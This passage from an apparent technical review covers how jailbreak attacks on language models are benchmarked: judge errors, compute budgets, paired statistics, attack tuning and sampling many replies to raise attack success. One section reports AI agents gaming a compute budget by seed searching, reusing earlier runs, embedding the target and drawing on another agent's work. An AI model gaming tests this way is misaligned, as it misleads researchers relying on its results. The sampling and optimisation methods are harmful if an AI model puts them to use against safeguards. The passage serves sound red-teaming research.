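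Other errors involved the chat template, the formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Some common software used templates that differed from the developer's own or put the wrong token at the end of a turn. Some templates insert the current date, so the same test can give different results on different days. The toolbox therefore saves every token the model receives at each step.

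Batched generation may also lower the ASR of some attacks more than others. Boreiko and colleagues found that generating replies in batches with bfloat16, a low-precision number format, could greatly reduce the ASR of attacks that search over tokens. Small rounding differences may break a suffix that barely works, but a readable prompt is probably less sensitive to them.

*AdversariaLLM* logs queries, elapsed time and FLOPs for every attack, and separates the compute used to optimise a prompt from the compute used to sample replies. These logs make budgets easier to match, but only if the code is correct. Before reporting that a new attack beats GCG, researchers should check that their implementation of GCG reproduces a known result.

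### The judge

Two judges can rank attacks differently even when the requests and the number of replies are the same. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on 50 requests. GCG and AutoDAN each had one final reply per request. On Vicuna-7B, a classifier trained on human preferences gave success rates of 36% for GCG and 4% for AutoDAN, while a Qwen3 model with written scoring instructions gave 34% and 64%.

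Another attack in the study translated requests into languages such as Zulu. Its average ASR was the highest of the eight attacks (96.0%) when the researchers scored replies by matching refusal phrases, and the lowest (2.7%) when Qwen3 judged them. They read 50 of Vicuna's replies to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

A short formula shows how judge errors affect a success rate. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. With one reply per request, the expected measured rate is

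$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each comply half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured compliance rates are 60% and 46%. The judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first model's replies, compared with 76% and 16% on the second's. A fair comparison therefore requires using the same judge throughout and checking that its error rates are similar for the attacks or models being compared.

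Changing a judge's instructions can matter as much as changing the judge. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 replies by hand and used Llama 3 70B as a judge with two sets of instructions. With the *JailbreakBench* instructions, it missed 42% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. With their own instructions, it missed 6% and wrongly flagged 10%. For an attack with a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate would be about 31% with the first set and 52% with the second.

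The same labels put the HarmBench classifier's accuracy at 92%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found accuracy as low as 45% for the same classifier on some replies from Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies labelled different kinds of replies. Boreiko and colleagues labelled replies from all their attacks, many of which usually failed, so their sample probably contained many obvious refusals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only flagged replies and measured accuracy on an equal mix of harmful and harmless ones. Its low figures describe hard cases, and a classifier can do poorly on those and still have high overall accuracy.

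### Judge errors over many tries

Hard cases matter most when an attack gets many tries. Suppose every reply is harmless and the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of $K$ replies is

$$1-(1-f)^K$$

With a false-positive rate of $f = 1\%$, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 50 tries would produce a false success on about 39.5% of requests. With the 4% rate that Boreiko and colleagues measured for the HarmBench classifier, ten tries would produce a false success on 34% of requests, compared with 4% for an attack that submits only one reply. These figures assume that errors on the same request are independent, which is rarely true, so real rates will differ, but an attack that submits more replies still benefits more from a judge with a fixed error rate.

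Nguyen and colleagues found that judging methods can disagree widely when each request is sampled many times. They sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B. With one reply per request, all three of their judging methods gave an ASR of 0%. With 100 replies per request, phrase matching gave 100%, the Qwen3 judge gave 50%, and one researcher's informal reading gave about 42%. Sampling did produce harmful replies, but phrase matching gave an ASR more than twice that of the informal reading.

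In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of the attacks on Gemma 3 1B. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. This correction may underestimate Best-of-N, because a false positive ends the run, even though a later reply might have been harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per request before stopping. If precision is 30% and errors are independent, at least one of five flagged replies is harmful with probability 0.83. The extra replies should count towards the attack's budget.

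A judge that samples its answers at random can give different verdicts on the same reply, so *The Great Pretender* (2026) requires several calls to agree before counting a success. This reduces accidental false positives but also discards real successes. If the judge recognises a harmful reply 90% of the time, five independent calls will all recognise it only 59% of the time. Repeated calls also cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes consistently.

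An attack that uses the judge's scores during its search may learn to exploit the judge. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, Qwen3 rewrote requests for PAP and also scored the final replies. Qwen3's scores gave PAP a 100% success rate on Vicuna, while a separate classifier's gave 18%. The researchers do not establish that the shared model caused this gap, but using a different model for the final evaluation would rule out that explanation.

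### Reply length and decoding

Reply length should be the same for every attack because it can change the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that the lower rates HarmBench found for longer replies reflect safer behaviour, since adding text to a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless. They think the judge's error rate probably changes with length.

Decoding settings control how the software picks each token. The most important is temperature, which sets how random the choice is. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies per request from Llama 2 under each of 49 settings. Except at the highest temperatures, the average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20%. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none. Temperature therefore matters more when an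 attack can sample repeatedly. Boreiko and colleagues set temperature to zero in their PRS runs so that the attack could not succeed through a lucky sample.

The system prompt can also affect some attacks more than others. Boreiko and colleagues used a safety-oriented system prompt for every model, and with it Gemma-7B often produced the target text and then immediately refused, which they did not see without the prompt. An attack that only raises the probability of the target text would lose more from this prompt than one that steers the whole reply.

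### Reporting more than one configuration

Most attacks have settings, such as suffix length or number of steps, and papers often report only the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should publish the ASR of every configuration they tested. They add two summaries. The Variant Sensitivity Measure shows how far the best result lies above the average:

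$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded.

Maple and colleagues ran PAIR on Mistral-7B with three sets of instructions for the attacker model and one, two or three rounds of conversation. Across the nine configurations, the highest success rate was 69%, the mean was 39.7%, and the VSM was 0.425. Much of that spread comes from the budget, since a one-round run gets a third as many replies as a three-round run. Among the three configurations with three rounds, the mean was 59% and the VSM fell to 0.14. Researchers should therefore calculate the VSM separately at each budget.

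Union Coverage needs similar care because combining attacks adds attempts. The three sets of instructions together succeeded on 88% of requests, but trying all three takes up to nine replies instead of three. Running the best set three times might have done as well, but Maple and colleagues did not test that. Their largest union, which combines 36 configurations of an attack that teaches the model a cipher, covers all 100 requests on Mistral-7B, compared with 81% for the best configuration, but judge errors also accumulate over 36 tries.

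The proposal is still worth following, because listing the results takes little extra work once the runs are done. Maple and colleagues accept that nobody can test every setting of GCG or PAIR, and ask only for results from the settings that researchers ran. They also accept that the best ASR correctly describes the strongest configuration tested. Readers need the other results to judge whether one attack was tuned more than its rival.

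### Statistical uncertainty

Small test sets leave a lot of room for chance. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent requests, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 requests, an ASR of 80% has an interval of 11 points either way, and an ASR of 70% has one of 13. If the attacks ran on separate sets of requests, the interval for the 10-point difference would run from −7 to 27 points. (The approximation is poor near 0% or 100%, where exact methods are better.)

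Running both attacks on the same requests allows a paired test. The test uses only the requests where exactly one attack succeeded, and compares how many each attack broke. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if both attacks were equally likely to be the one that succeeded on each of these requests.

| Requests | ASR of A and B | Only A succeeded | Only B succeeded | p-value |
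|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80%, 70% | 5 | 0 | 6% |
| 50 | 80%, 70% | 10 | 5 | 30% |
| 200 | 80%, 70% | 40 | 20 | 1.3% |

The first two rows have identical ASRs, so readers cannot work out the paired result from those alone. Papers should publish the outcome for each request, or at least the two middle counts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing differences question by question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than comparing averages, and that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

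A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. GCG draws its candidate swaps at random, so it may break a different set of requests with another seed. Researchers can account for this by running each attack with several seeds and comparing the attacks' success rates on each request. Reporting only the best of ten seeds would give the attack ten times the stated compute. *AdversariaLLM* warns that results can differ slightly between machines even when the seed is fixed.

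Running ten seeds on each of 50 requests produces 500 results that are not independent. If every seed gives the same outcome on a given request, the extra runs add no information, and treating them as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. *evalci* (2026), a software library for calculating such intervals, notes that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

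Comparing many attacks also increases the risk of finding a false difference. Five attacks make ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference 40% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends combining pairing with a correction for the number of comparisons.

### A reporting table

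Nguyen and colleagues list the records another researcher would need to check a success rate. The table below, with a column for each attack, condenses their list and adds the compute, preparation and pairing details discussed above.

| Item | What to enter | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Definition of harmful compliance; whether the ASR counts requests or replies | | |
| Test requests | Source, number and selection rule | | |
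| Target model | Version, number format, system prompt and chat template | | |
| Attacker's limits | Access to weights, maximum added length, any text filter, and whether the attack was adapted to it | | |
| Preparation | FLOPs or "unknown"; models, requests and judge used; overlap with the test requests | | |
| Compute per request | Forward passes, backward passes and generated tokens for each model; limit, and average including failures | | |
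| Replies | Number generated and number judged per request; stopping rule | | |
| Decoding | Temperature, other sampling settings and maximum reply length | | |
| Judge | Version, instructions and threshold; error rates on this attack's replies; any role in the search | | |
| Configurations | ASR and budget of each one tested; how the main one was chosen | | |
| Code | Version; a known result it reproduces; whether prompts survive conversion to text and back | | |
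| Result | ASR and 95% interval at each budget; number of seeds | | |
| Paired result | Requests that only this attack broke, at the same budget and seed | | |

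## What equal-compute comparisons have found

Papers that introduce a new attack usually report that it beats GCG while using less compute or time. In 2024, three such papers claimed to save anywhere from a third of GCG's compute to nine-tenths of its running time. In 2026, *Claudini* ran 33 attacks, including GCG and these three, on a new task with the same FLOP budget for each, and none of the three did better than GCG.

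### Savings claimed by individual papers

Geisler and colleagues reported that PGD reached the same results as GCG up to ten times faster. With one minute per request on Vicuna 7B, PGD succeeded on 87 of 100 requests and GCG on 83, a gap that chance could easily produce in a sample this small. GCG completed only about 18 steps in a minute, far fewer than its usual 500, so the result applies to very short runs. The two attacks used similar amounts of compute. PGD's 1,700 steps took the equivalent of 5,100 to 6,800 forward passes, depending on how the backward pass is counted, and GCG's 18 steps took about 4,700.

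Hu and colleagues compared ADC with GCG on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, an early benchmark. The version of ADC that used the least compute, ADC+, runs ADC from eight starting points, then runs 100 steps of GCG if none of them works. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ADC+ succeeded on 96.5% of requests in an average of 8.2 minutes, while GCG succeeded on 53.8% in 20.6 minutes. On Vicuna and Zephyr, GCG succeeded on at least 98% of requests, and ADC+ took about half as long.

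By the paper's count, the compute limit of ADC+ is 67% of GCG's, or 82% if a backward pass counts as two forward passes. The runtimes differ partly because runs stop once they succeed, and ADC+ succeeds more often. On Llama-2, 96% of ADC+ runs stopped early, compared with 53% of GCG runs.

*Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) claims to cut the number of candidate scorings per request from 256,000 to 32,000. The attack keeps GCG's loop but chooses candidates more carefully and never scores the same suffix twice. The table shows its results on Llama-2-7B after 500 steps. The harmfulness score, which the paper calls ASR, is the average rating of the best reply from ten suffixes per request, not a share of requests.

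| Attack | Candidates per step | Final loss | Harmfulness score | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 512 | 0.247 | 65.5% | 49 min |
| GCG | 64 | 0.350 | 58.2% | 7 min |
| Faster-GCG | 512 | 0.244 | 67.2% | 49 min |
| Faster-GCG | 64 | 0.268 | 66.0% | 7 min |

Faster-GCG with 64 candidates matches the attack success rate of GCG with 512 in a seventh of the time, saving 42 minutes. Reducing GCG's own candidates from 512 to 64 saves the same amount of time and lowers its success rate by only 7 points. At equal compute, Faster-GCG leads GCG by 8 points when both use 64 candidates and by 2 points when both use 512.

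With 64 candidates, Faster-GCG's average success rate across five models is 69.5%, 3.7 points above GCG's 65.8%. The paper's abstract reports a higher average of 78.1%, but for a version that uses a 40-token string instead of a 20-token one and can place it before the request. GCG had less freedom, so that version's lead does not measure efficiency alone.

### A common test of 33 attacks

*Claudini* compared 33 attacks from 2019 to 2026 on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each attack had $10^{17}$ FLOPs to find a 15-token suffix that would make a model produce ten random tokens. Random targets isolate the quality of the search, because phrases that tend to overcome a refusal give an attack no advantage.

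The results are losses, so lower is better. The paper's formula sums the loss over the ten target tokens, but the reported values only make sense as averages per token. Read that way, GCG's mean loss of 4.43 over the five models corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.2% for each target token. The best result for a published attack at its default settings, a loss of 3.23, corresponds to about 4%. Both probabilities are too low for the attacks to reliably produce the whole target.

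Seven entries had a lower mean loss than GCG, two of them versions of the same attack. PGD (4.44) and ADC (4.47) had about the same mean loss as GCG. GCG's loss had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.9 across targets, so differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful. Faster-GCG came 23rd with a mean loss of about 10.8, behind an attack that uses no gradients.

Results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. ADC had the lowest loss of any attack on Gemma-2-2B, at 0.27 compared with 1.78 for GCG, but on Llama-2-7B its loss was 6.63, higher than GCG's 4.15.

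### Tuning as hidden compute

The best settings for an attack depend on the task and the budget. *Claudini* used Optuna, a program that automatically searches for good settings, to try 100 combinations of settings for each of 25 attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B. It then tested the twelve most promising tuned attacks on new targets and all five models. The table shows mean losses for the attacks that beat GCG and for the three from 2024.

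| Attack | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| TAO | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| I-GCG | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| AttnGCG | 3.76 | 3.68 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| MC-GCG | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Probe Sampling | 4.10 | not reported |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| PGD | 4.44 | not reported |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |
| Faster-GCG | about 10.8 | not reported |

Tuning lowered GCG's mean loss by 1.17, about as much as switching from GCG to the best untuned attack. Five of the seven entries that beat GCG at default settings fell behind tuned GCG. A researcher who tunes a new attack and compares it with GCG at default settings could therefore report an improvement that comes entirely from tuning.

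Some later attacks still outperform GCG when all are tuned the same way. I-GCG reached 2.51 and MAC 2.74, compared with 3.26 for GCG (lower is better).

Tuning on one model can also make an attack worse on others. Tuning ADC on Qwen lowered its loss on that model from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised its loss on each of the other four. GCG, also tuned only on Qwen, improved on all five models.

Even on the same model, the gain is smaller on new targets. I-GCG-LSGM's loss on Qwen fell by 2.08 on the targets used for tuning but by 1.57 on new ones. Papers that tune and test on the same requests will therefore tend to overstate their results. Geisler and colleagues tried 128 combinations of settings for PGD on 50 of their 100 test requests but describe no such search for GCG.

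Reported budgets leave out the compute used for tuning. At PGD's speed of 28.2 steps a second, 128 trials of 1,000 steps on 50 requests would take about 63 hours on one GPU, enough for 3,800 one-minute attacks. In *Claudini*, if each trial used five targets, as the paper's other experiments on this task did, tuning one attack took

$$100 \times 5 \times 10^{17} = 5 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

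Spread over 50 requests, tuning adds $10^{18}$ FLOPs to each attack, ten times the stated budget. Researchers should report this compute separately, like other preparation, and give every attack the same tuning budget. *Claudini* recommends either comparing a new attack with tuned baselines or tuning the new attack in the same way.

### Why the common test disagrees with the original papers

*Claudini* removed many components it classed as specific to jailbreaking, which changed some attacks a great deal. PRS, the random search that had the highest ASR in the experiments of Boreiko and colleagues, ranked 27th of 33 without its hand-written template, its prepared starting suffix and the judge used to decide when to stop. The drop suggests that much of PRS's success comes from the template and starting suffix, neither of which is included in its FLOP count.

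*Claudini* also tested REINFORCE-GCG without an essential part. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), the attack generates several replies at each step and uses a judge's ratings of them to guide the search. A step can take 9.4 times as long as an ordinary GCG step. *Claudini* replaced the ratings with the share of target tokens that each reply reproduced. When the target is random, nearly every reply reproduces none of it, so the extra replies add computation but give the search almost no information. REINFORCE-GCG came third from last in *Claudini*'s comparison.

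Hu and colleagues found that ADC succeeded far more often than GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but in *Claudini* ADC had a higher loss than GCG on Llama-2-7B. *Claudini* left ADC unchanged, so the removed components cannot explain the difference. The size of the budget probably doesn't explain it either, because at 25 tokens per pass, $10^{17}$ FLOPs allow about 286,000 forward passes on a 7-billion-parameter model, close to the 320,000 in a full ADC run.

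The random targets are a more likely cause. ADC narrows its blends of tokens only as the model predicts more of the target correctly. If the model keeps getting random tokens wrong, the blends stay wide, and converting them to real tokens undoes much of the progress. ADC's very low loss on Gemma-2-2B fits this explanation. The same budget allows more steps on a smaller model, and the attack got close to producing the target there.

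*Claudini*'s accounting also puts PGD and ADC at a disadvantage. It counts a backward pass as two forward passes, which is too high for a program that doesn't compute weight gradients. If it counted the two passes equally, both attacks would get a third more steps from the same budget, while GCG would gain almost nothing. That might turn their tie with GCG into a small lead.

The results for Faster-GCG are the hardest to explain. On Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues report a lower loss for Faster-GCG (0.268) than for GCG (0.350). *Claudini* reports the reverse, with a loss of 12.38 for Faster-GCG and 4.15 for GCG. *Claudini* removed nothing from Faster-GCG, and both papers measured loss, so neither a missing component nor the choice of measure explains the disagreement.

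Nobody has isolated the cause, but the remaining explanations are the random targets, the settings and the code. In Li and colleagues' own tests, turning off the record of suffixes already scored raised the attack's loss to 0.563, well above GCG's, so a small difference between two programs could matter a great deal. The current text of their paper includes a model released in February 2026, so the paper has changed since 2024, and *Claudini* may have implemented an earlier version.

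The name I-GCG refers to different attacks in Li and colleagues' tables and in *Claudini*, which lists Li and colleagues' attack as MC-GCG.

The common test is still a valid measure of how well an attack searches for an arbitrary output, but the original papers measured how well an attack gets past a refusal. An attack can do this well because it uses knowledge about refusals, and someone choosing an attack to test a model's safety training has no reason to remove that knowledge.

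### Success rates on held-out requests

*Claudini* also tested whether AI agents could design better attacks. In the main runs, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and results of existing attacks, wrote a new version, tested it and repeated the process about a hundred times. Its two best versions tied at a mean loss of 1.85 on the random-token task, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned attack. But neither beat GCG on Llama-2-7B, where their losses were 4.17 and 4.49, compared with 4.15 for untuned GCG and 3.05 for tuned GCG.

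The paper then measured success rates on requests that the agent had not seen. One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that decides whether a written policy allows a message. An attack succeeded if the model passed a harmful message as safe. With $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs per request, the agent's best attack succeeded on 40% of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. GCG, I-GCG, MAC and TAO each succeeded on at most 10%.

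The agent's attack succeeded on 16 requests, and each published attack succeeded on at most four. A paired test would give a p-value of about 1% even if the two attacks being compared had no successes in common. But the agent had already run 96 experiments on this model, while the Optuna search for the published attacks used Qwen, so part of the lead may come from tuning on this model.

The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. The agents had developed their attacks on the random-token task rather than on this model, but each attack still optimised its suffixes on Meta-SecAlign itself. With $10^{18}$ FLOPs per request, the best attacks by Claude and by another model, Kimi K2.6, made Meta-SecAlign print a chosen word on all 50 test documents. The strongest tuned baseline succeeded on 82%. An earlier version of the paper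 reported the same 100% for the agents' attacks but only 56% for the best baseline, so the stronger baseline reduced the reported lead from 44 percentage points to 18.

In both tests, success depended on making the model produce a short, exact output. The loss measures almost the same thing, which may be why attacks designed to lower the loss did so well. An ordinary jailbreak also needs the model to continue with a harmful answer, which these tests do not measure. The Meta-SecAlign attacks worked directly on tokens without checking that typed text would produce the same tokens, so some of the successful suffixes may be impossible to submit through a chat service.

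### How the agents got around the budget

The agent working on gpt-oss-safeguard had $10^{15}$ FLOPs for each run and one request to practise on. It reduced the loss on that request from 4.969 to 1.188 by improving the attack. When it ran out of improvements, it turned to reward hacking, which means lowering the loss in ways that defeated the purpose of the test. Searching for a lucky random seed brought the loss to 0.602, and starting each run from the suffix that the previous run found brought it to 0.028. These changes did not help on held-out requests.

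Starting from an earlier run's result is a simple way to exceed a compute budget without breaking the per-run limit. *Claudini* lists one version of this method and 49 variants. If each continued from the one before, the last suffix would have taken up to 50 runs to produce, or $5 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs.

On the random-token task, the suffix was longer than the target, so a different agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, put the target into the starting suffix. The model then mainly had to repeat tokens from its input. Loss on new targets was only 0.04, but on Meta-SecAlign the method did worse than the best tuned baseline. In a separate run, Codex found that another agent was using the same GPUs and tried to build on that agent's solutions. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

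Human researchers can do most of these things too, sometimes without noticing. The table suggests a rule for each.

| What the agents did | What the budget missed | A rule that would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Made the suffix longer than allowed | A larger set of possible suffixes | The test program enforces the length |
| Tried many random seeds and kept the best | Compute used by the discarded runs | Every seed tried counts, or the tester chooses the seeds |
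| Started from an earlier run's suffix | Compute used by all the earlier runs | The tester supplies the starting suffix, or earlier runs count |
| Put the target into the starting suffix | Information about the answer | The starting suffix must not depend on the target |
| Looked at another agent's solutions | Work done outside the run | Runs are isolated, and papers list any outside material |

Budget rules work best when the test program enforces them and the final requests stay hidden until the attack is finished. Testing on held-out requests exposed the seed search and the reused suffixes. It did not expose the trick with the target, which worked equally well on new random targets and was exposed only by testing on a different task.

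### Optimisation compared with prompting

The random-token task cannot be used to rank attacks such as PAIR, which have no suffix to optimise. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared attacks with and without a suffix on harmful requests, covering four families: optimisation, repeated rewriting by a language model, sampling many attempts, and genetic search. For each family, they plotted a success score against FLOPs and fitted the saturating exponential used earlier for the two invented attacks, in which success levels off at $A$ and $C_0$ sets how much compute that takes.

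Prompting attacks tended to need the least compute. To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of update from the same state and found that rewriting improved the prompt more effectively. Prompting attacks also had high success rates, and their text was hard to recognise as an attack. Jailbreaks were typically easier for misinformation requests than for other requests.

Fitted curves are only reliable over the range of budgets that researchers tested. When $C$ is much smaller than $C_0$, the curve is close to the straight line $AC/C_0$, so researchers can estimate the ratio $A/C_0$ from the data but not $A$ itself. For example, a curve with $A = 0.9$ and $C_0 = 100$ levels off at 90%, and one with $A = 0.5$ and $C_0 = 53$ levels off at 50%, but the two stay within about 0.1 percentage points of each other for all budgets up to 10. Researchers can therefore learn little from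 a short GCG run about the success rate that a long one would reach.

Like Wang and colleagues, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that prompting needs fewer FLOPs than GCG, but they stopped GCG after ten steps. Boreiko and colleagues allowed up to 500 steps, and GCG's final success rate was twice that of PAIR, a prompting attack. These results can both hold if PAIR has the higher success rate at small compute budgets and GCG has it at large ones, although the studies also used different models, system prompts and judges.

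Prompting attacks vary widely in success rate and in how many model calls they need. He et al. gave every attack up to 100 replies from the target and averaged the results over five models. Best-of-N, which has no attacker model, succeeded on 81.3% of requests and beat six of the seven attacks that use one. CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed templates, reached 90.7% with at most eight replies. ReNeLLM, in which an attacker model rewrites the request, reached 98.7% with an average of 3.9 replies, but it called the attacker model many times before sending anything to the target. None of the seven attacks with an attacker model was efficient in calls to both the attacker and the target.

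The advantage of prompting may also shrink as targets improve. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models and found that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. Maintaining the same success rate against a stronger target would require a stronger attacker model, which usually takes more FLOPs per token. GCG has no attacker model, so this limit does not apply to it.

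### Attack compute and defence compute

Developers can also use compute to make a model harder to attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared how much compute attackers and defenders need. The defender used adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks a model and trains it on the results. The attacker used GCG, BEAST or a baseline that tries random tokens. Most tasks were classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam. In these tasks, an attack succeeded if its suffix made the model misclassify a text it had classified correctly without the suffix. Using classification allowed the researchers to include models as small as 7.6 million parameters, which are too weak to answer harmful requests.

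For each model size, Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute needed for a fixed success rate against the compute used for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. A straight line on such a plot means that

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

where $s$ is the slope. With a slope of 1, the attacker has to double its compute whenever the defender does. With a slope of 0.5, the attacker only has to double its compute when the defender quadruples its own. On the spam task, with GCG and a success rate of 2%, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so attack success rises if both sides double their compute.

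The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, the defender could eventually have the advantage in sufficiently large models. They are extrapolating from models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and they had to correct some of the compute figures by hand after finding a bug in their code.

The slope shows whose compute must grow faster, but not who uses more in total. The defender trains a model once, while the attacker needs compute for every text. The attacker may therefore need far less compute than the defender for a single target, but far more for millions of targets.

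In Howe and colleagues' study, model size alone gave no reliable protection. Among models without adversarial training, GCG succeeded on nearly all movie reviews against the smallest and on fewer than 20% against the largest. On the spam task, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG's success fell steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, but those models had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Most of Howe and colleagues' models had no such training, so the results do not contradict each other.

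## Dividing the budget between optimising a prompt and sampling replies

A 250-step GCG run uses more than 99.99% of its FLOPs to search for a suffix and the rest to generate a single reply. With the same budget, an attacker could stop the search slightly sooner and request many replies to the resulting prompt. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal on the first try may get a harmful answer on the tenth or hundredth. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) studied how best to split a budget between optimising the prompt and sampling replies, and concluded that most attacks sample far too few replies.

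### The allocation problem

Suppose an attack changes its prompt over $T$ steps and requests $n_t$ replies to the prompt it has at step $t$. The attacker chooses $T$ and the list of reply counts $\mathbf{n} = (n_1, \dots, n_T)$ to solve

$$\max_{\mathbf{n},\,T}\ \mathrm{SAA}(q, \mathbf{n}, T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(C_t^{\text{opt}} + \sum_{k=1}^{n_t} C_{t,k}^{\text{sample}}\right) \le B$$

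Here $q$ is the harmful request and $\mathrm{SAA}$ (for "sampling-aware attack") is the harmfulness of the worst reply the attack obtains. $C_t^{\text{opt}}$ is the compute for optimisation step $t$, $C_{t,k}^{\text{sample}}$ is the compute for the $k$-th reply to that step's prompt, and $B$ is the budget. Ordinary GCG sets $n_t$ to one at the last step and zero at every other step. Best-of-N sets $n_t$ to one at every step and replaces optimisation with random changes. Nearly all the published attacks that Beyer and colleagues list sample at most one reply per prompt.

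There are too many possible reply lists to test them all, so the study compares three simple schedules:

- **Optimise-then-sample** takes every reply from the final prompt.
- **Uniform sampling** spreads the replies evenly over all the steps.
- **Block sampling** spreads them over the last few steps.

With 250 steps and 50 replies, for example, the first schedule samples all 50 from the last prompt, the second samples one every five steps, and the third might sample ten from each of the last five prompts. Waiting until the end means every reply comes from a prompt optimised for all 250 steps, but spreading the replies out protects against a final prompt that happens to be worse than earlier ones.

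### What a step costs in replies

The best split depends on how much compute an optimisation step takes relative to sampling a reply. The table gives this ratio for five attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, with replies of 256 tokens.

| Attack | Replies that use as many FLOPs as one step |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE-GCG | 392 |
| AutoDAN | 322 |
| GCG | 92 |
| BEAST | 45 |
| PAIR, with a 13-billion-parameter attacker model | 35 |

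At 92 replies per step, 100 replies use as much compute as 1.1 GCG steps. The paper's raw FLOP counts give nearly the same answer. The model processes the prompt once, for $3.2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs, and each reply then takes $3.8 \times 10^{12}$, so 100 replies take

$$3.2 \times 10^{12} + 100 \times 3.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{14}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

A GCG step takes $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs, so the replies use as much compute as 1.2 steps. Stopping a 250-step run two steps early would free enough compute for about 170 replies. The table's ratios are approximate, because some disagree with the raw counts. For AutoDAN, the raw counts imply 421 replies per step, while the table gives 322.

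The GCG ratio also depends on caching. By the formula given earlier, a step with 512 candidates of 100 tokens each would use as many FLOPs as about 200 replies. The figure here is lower because Beyer and colleagues don't count cached tokens. Their GCG total corresponds to about 43 tokens per candidate, although the whole prompt was about 213 tokens long. Without a cache, one step would use as much compute as more than 400 replies.

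Judging the replies adds to the compute that sampling uses, and the allocation formula doesn't include it. If each judge call takes 8 trillion FLOPs, as estimated earlier, 100 judged replies use as much compute as 3.6 GCG steps, which is still a small share of a 250-step run.

Savings in time are less certain, because generating one reply without batching takes about as long as a GCG step. Beyer and colleagues say that the savings in wall-clock time match the FLOP savings only with batching and faster generation methods.

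### What more replies achieved

The study ran the five attacks on the first 100 HarmBench requests against four open-weight models. Two were ordinary safety-trained models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The other two had extra defences. One was a Llama 3 8B model with Circuit Breakers, and the other was a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B, trained to return to refusing even after it has begun to comply. The researchers saved the prompt from every step of every attack and sampled replies to each one at a temperature of 0.7, so they could test any schedule on the same data. StrongREJECT, a judge model that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, rated the replies, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success.

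In the best cases, sampling more replies raised ASR by 37 percentage points at equal FLOPs, or reached the same ASR with a hundredth of the compute. On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG reached an ASR of 37% with 250 steps and one reply, and 46% with only five steps and 50 replies, which took about a 45th of the compute. Optimisation still helped, because 250 steps followed by 50 replies reached 79%. The extra replies added 0.2% to the compute of the 250-step run with one reply.

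Sampling 100 to 200 replies matched the harmfulness of an ordinary run with the least compute. For higher targets, GCG on Llama 3.1 8B did best with close to 500 replies, the most tested, so the true optimum may be higher. The three schedules performed about equally well. BEAST and PAIR also gained from extra replies on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

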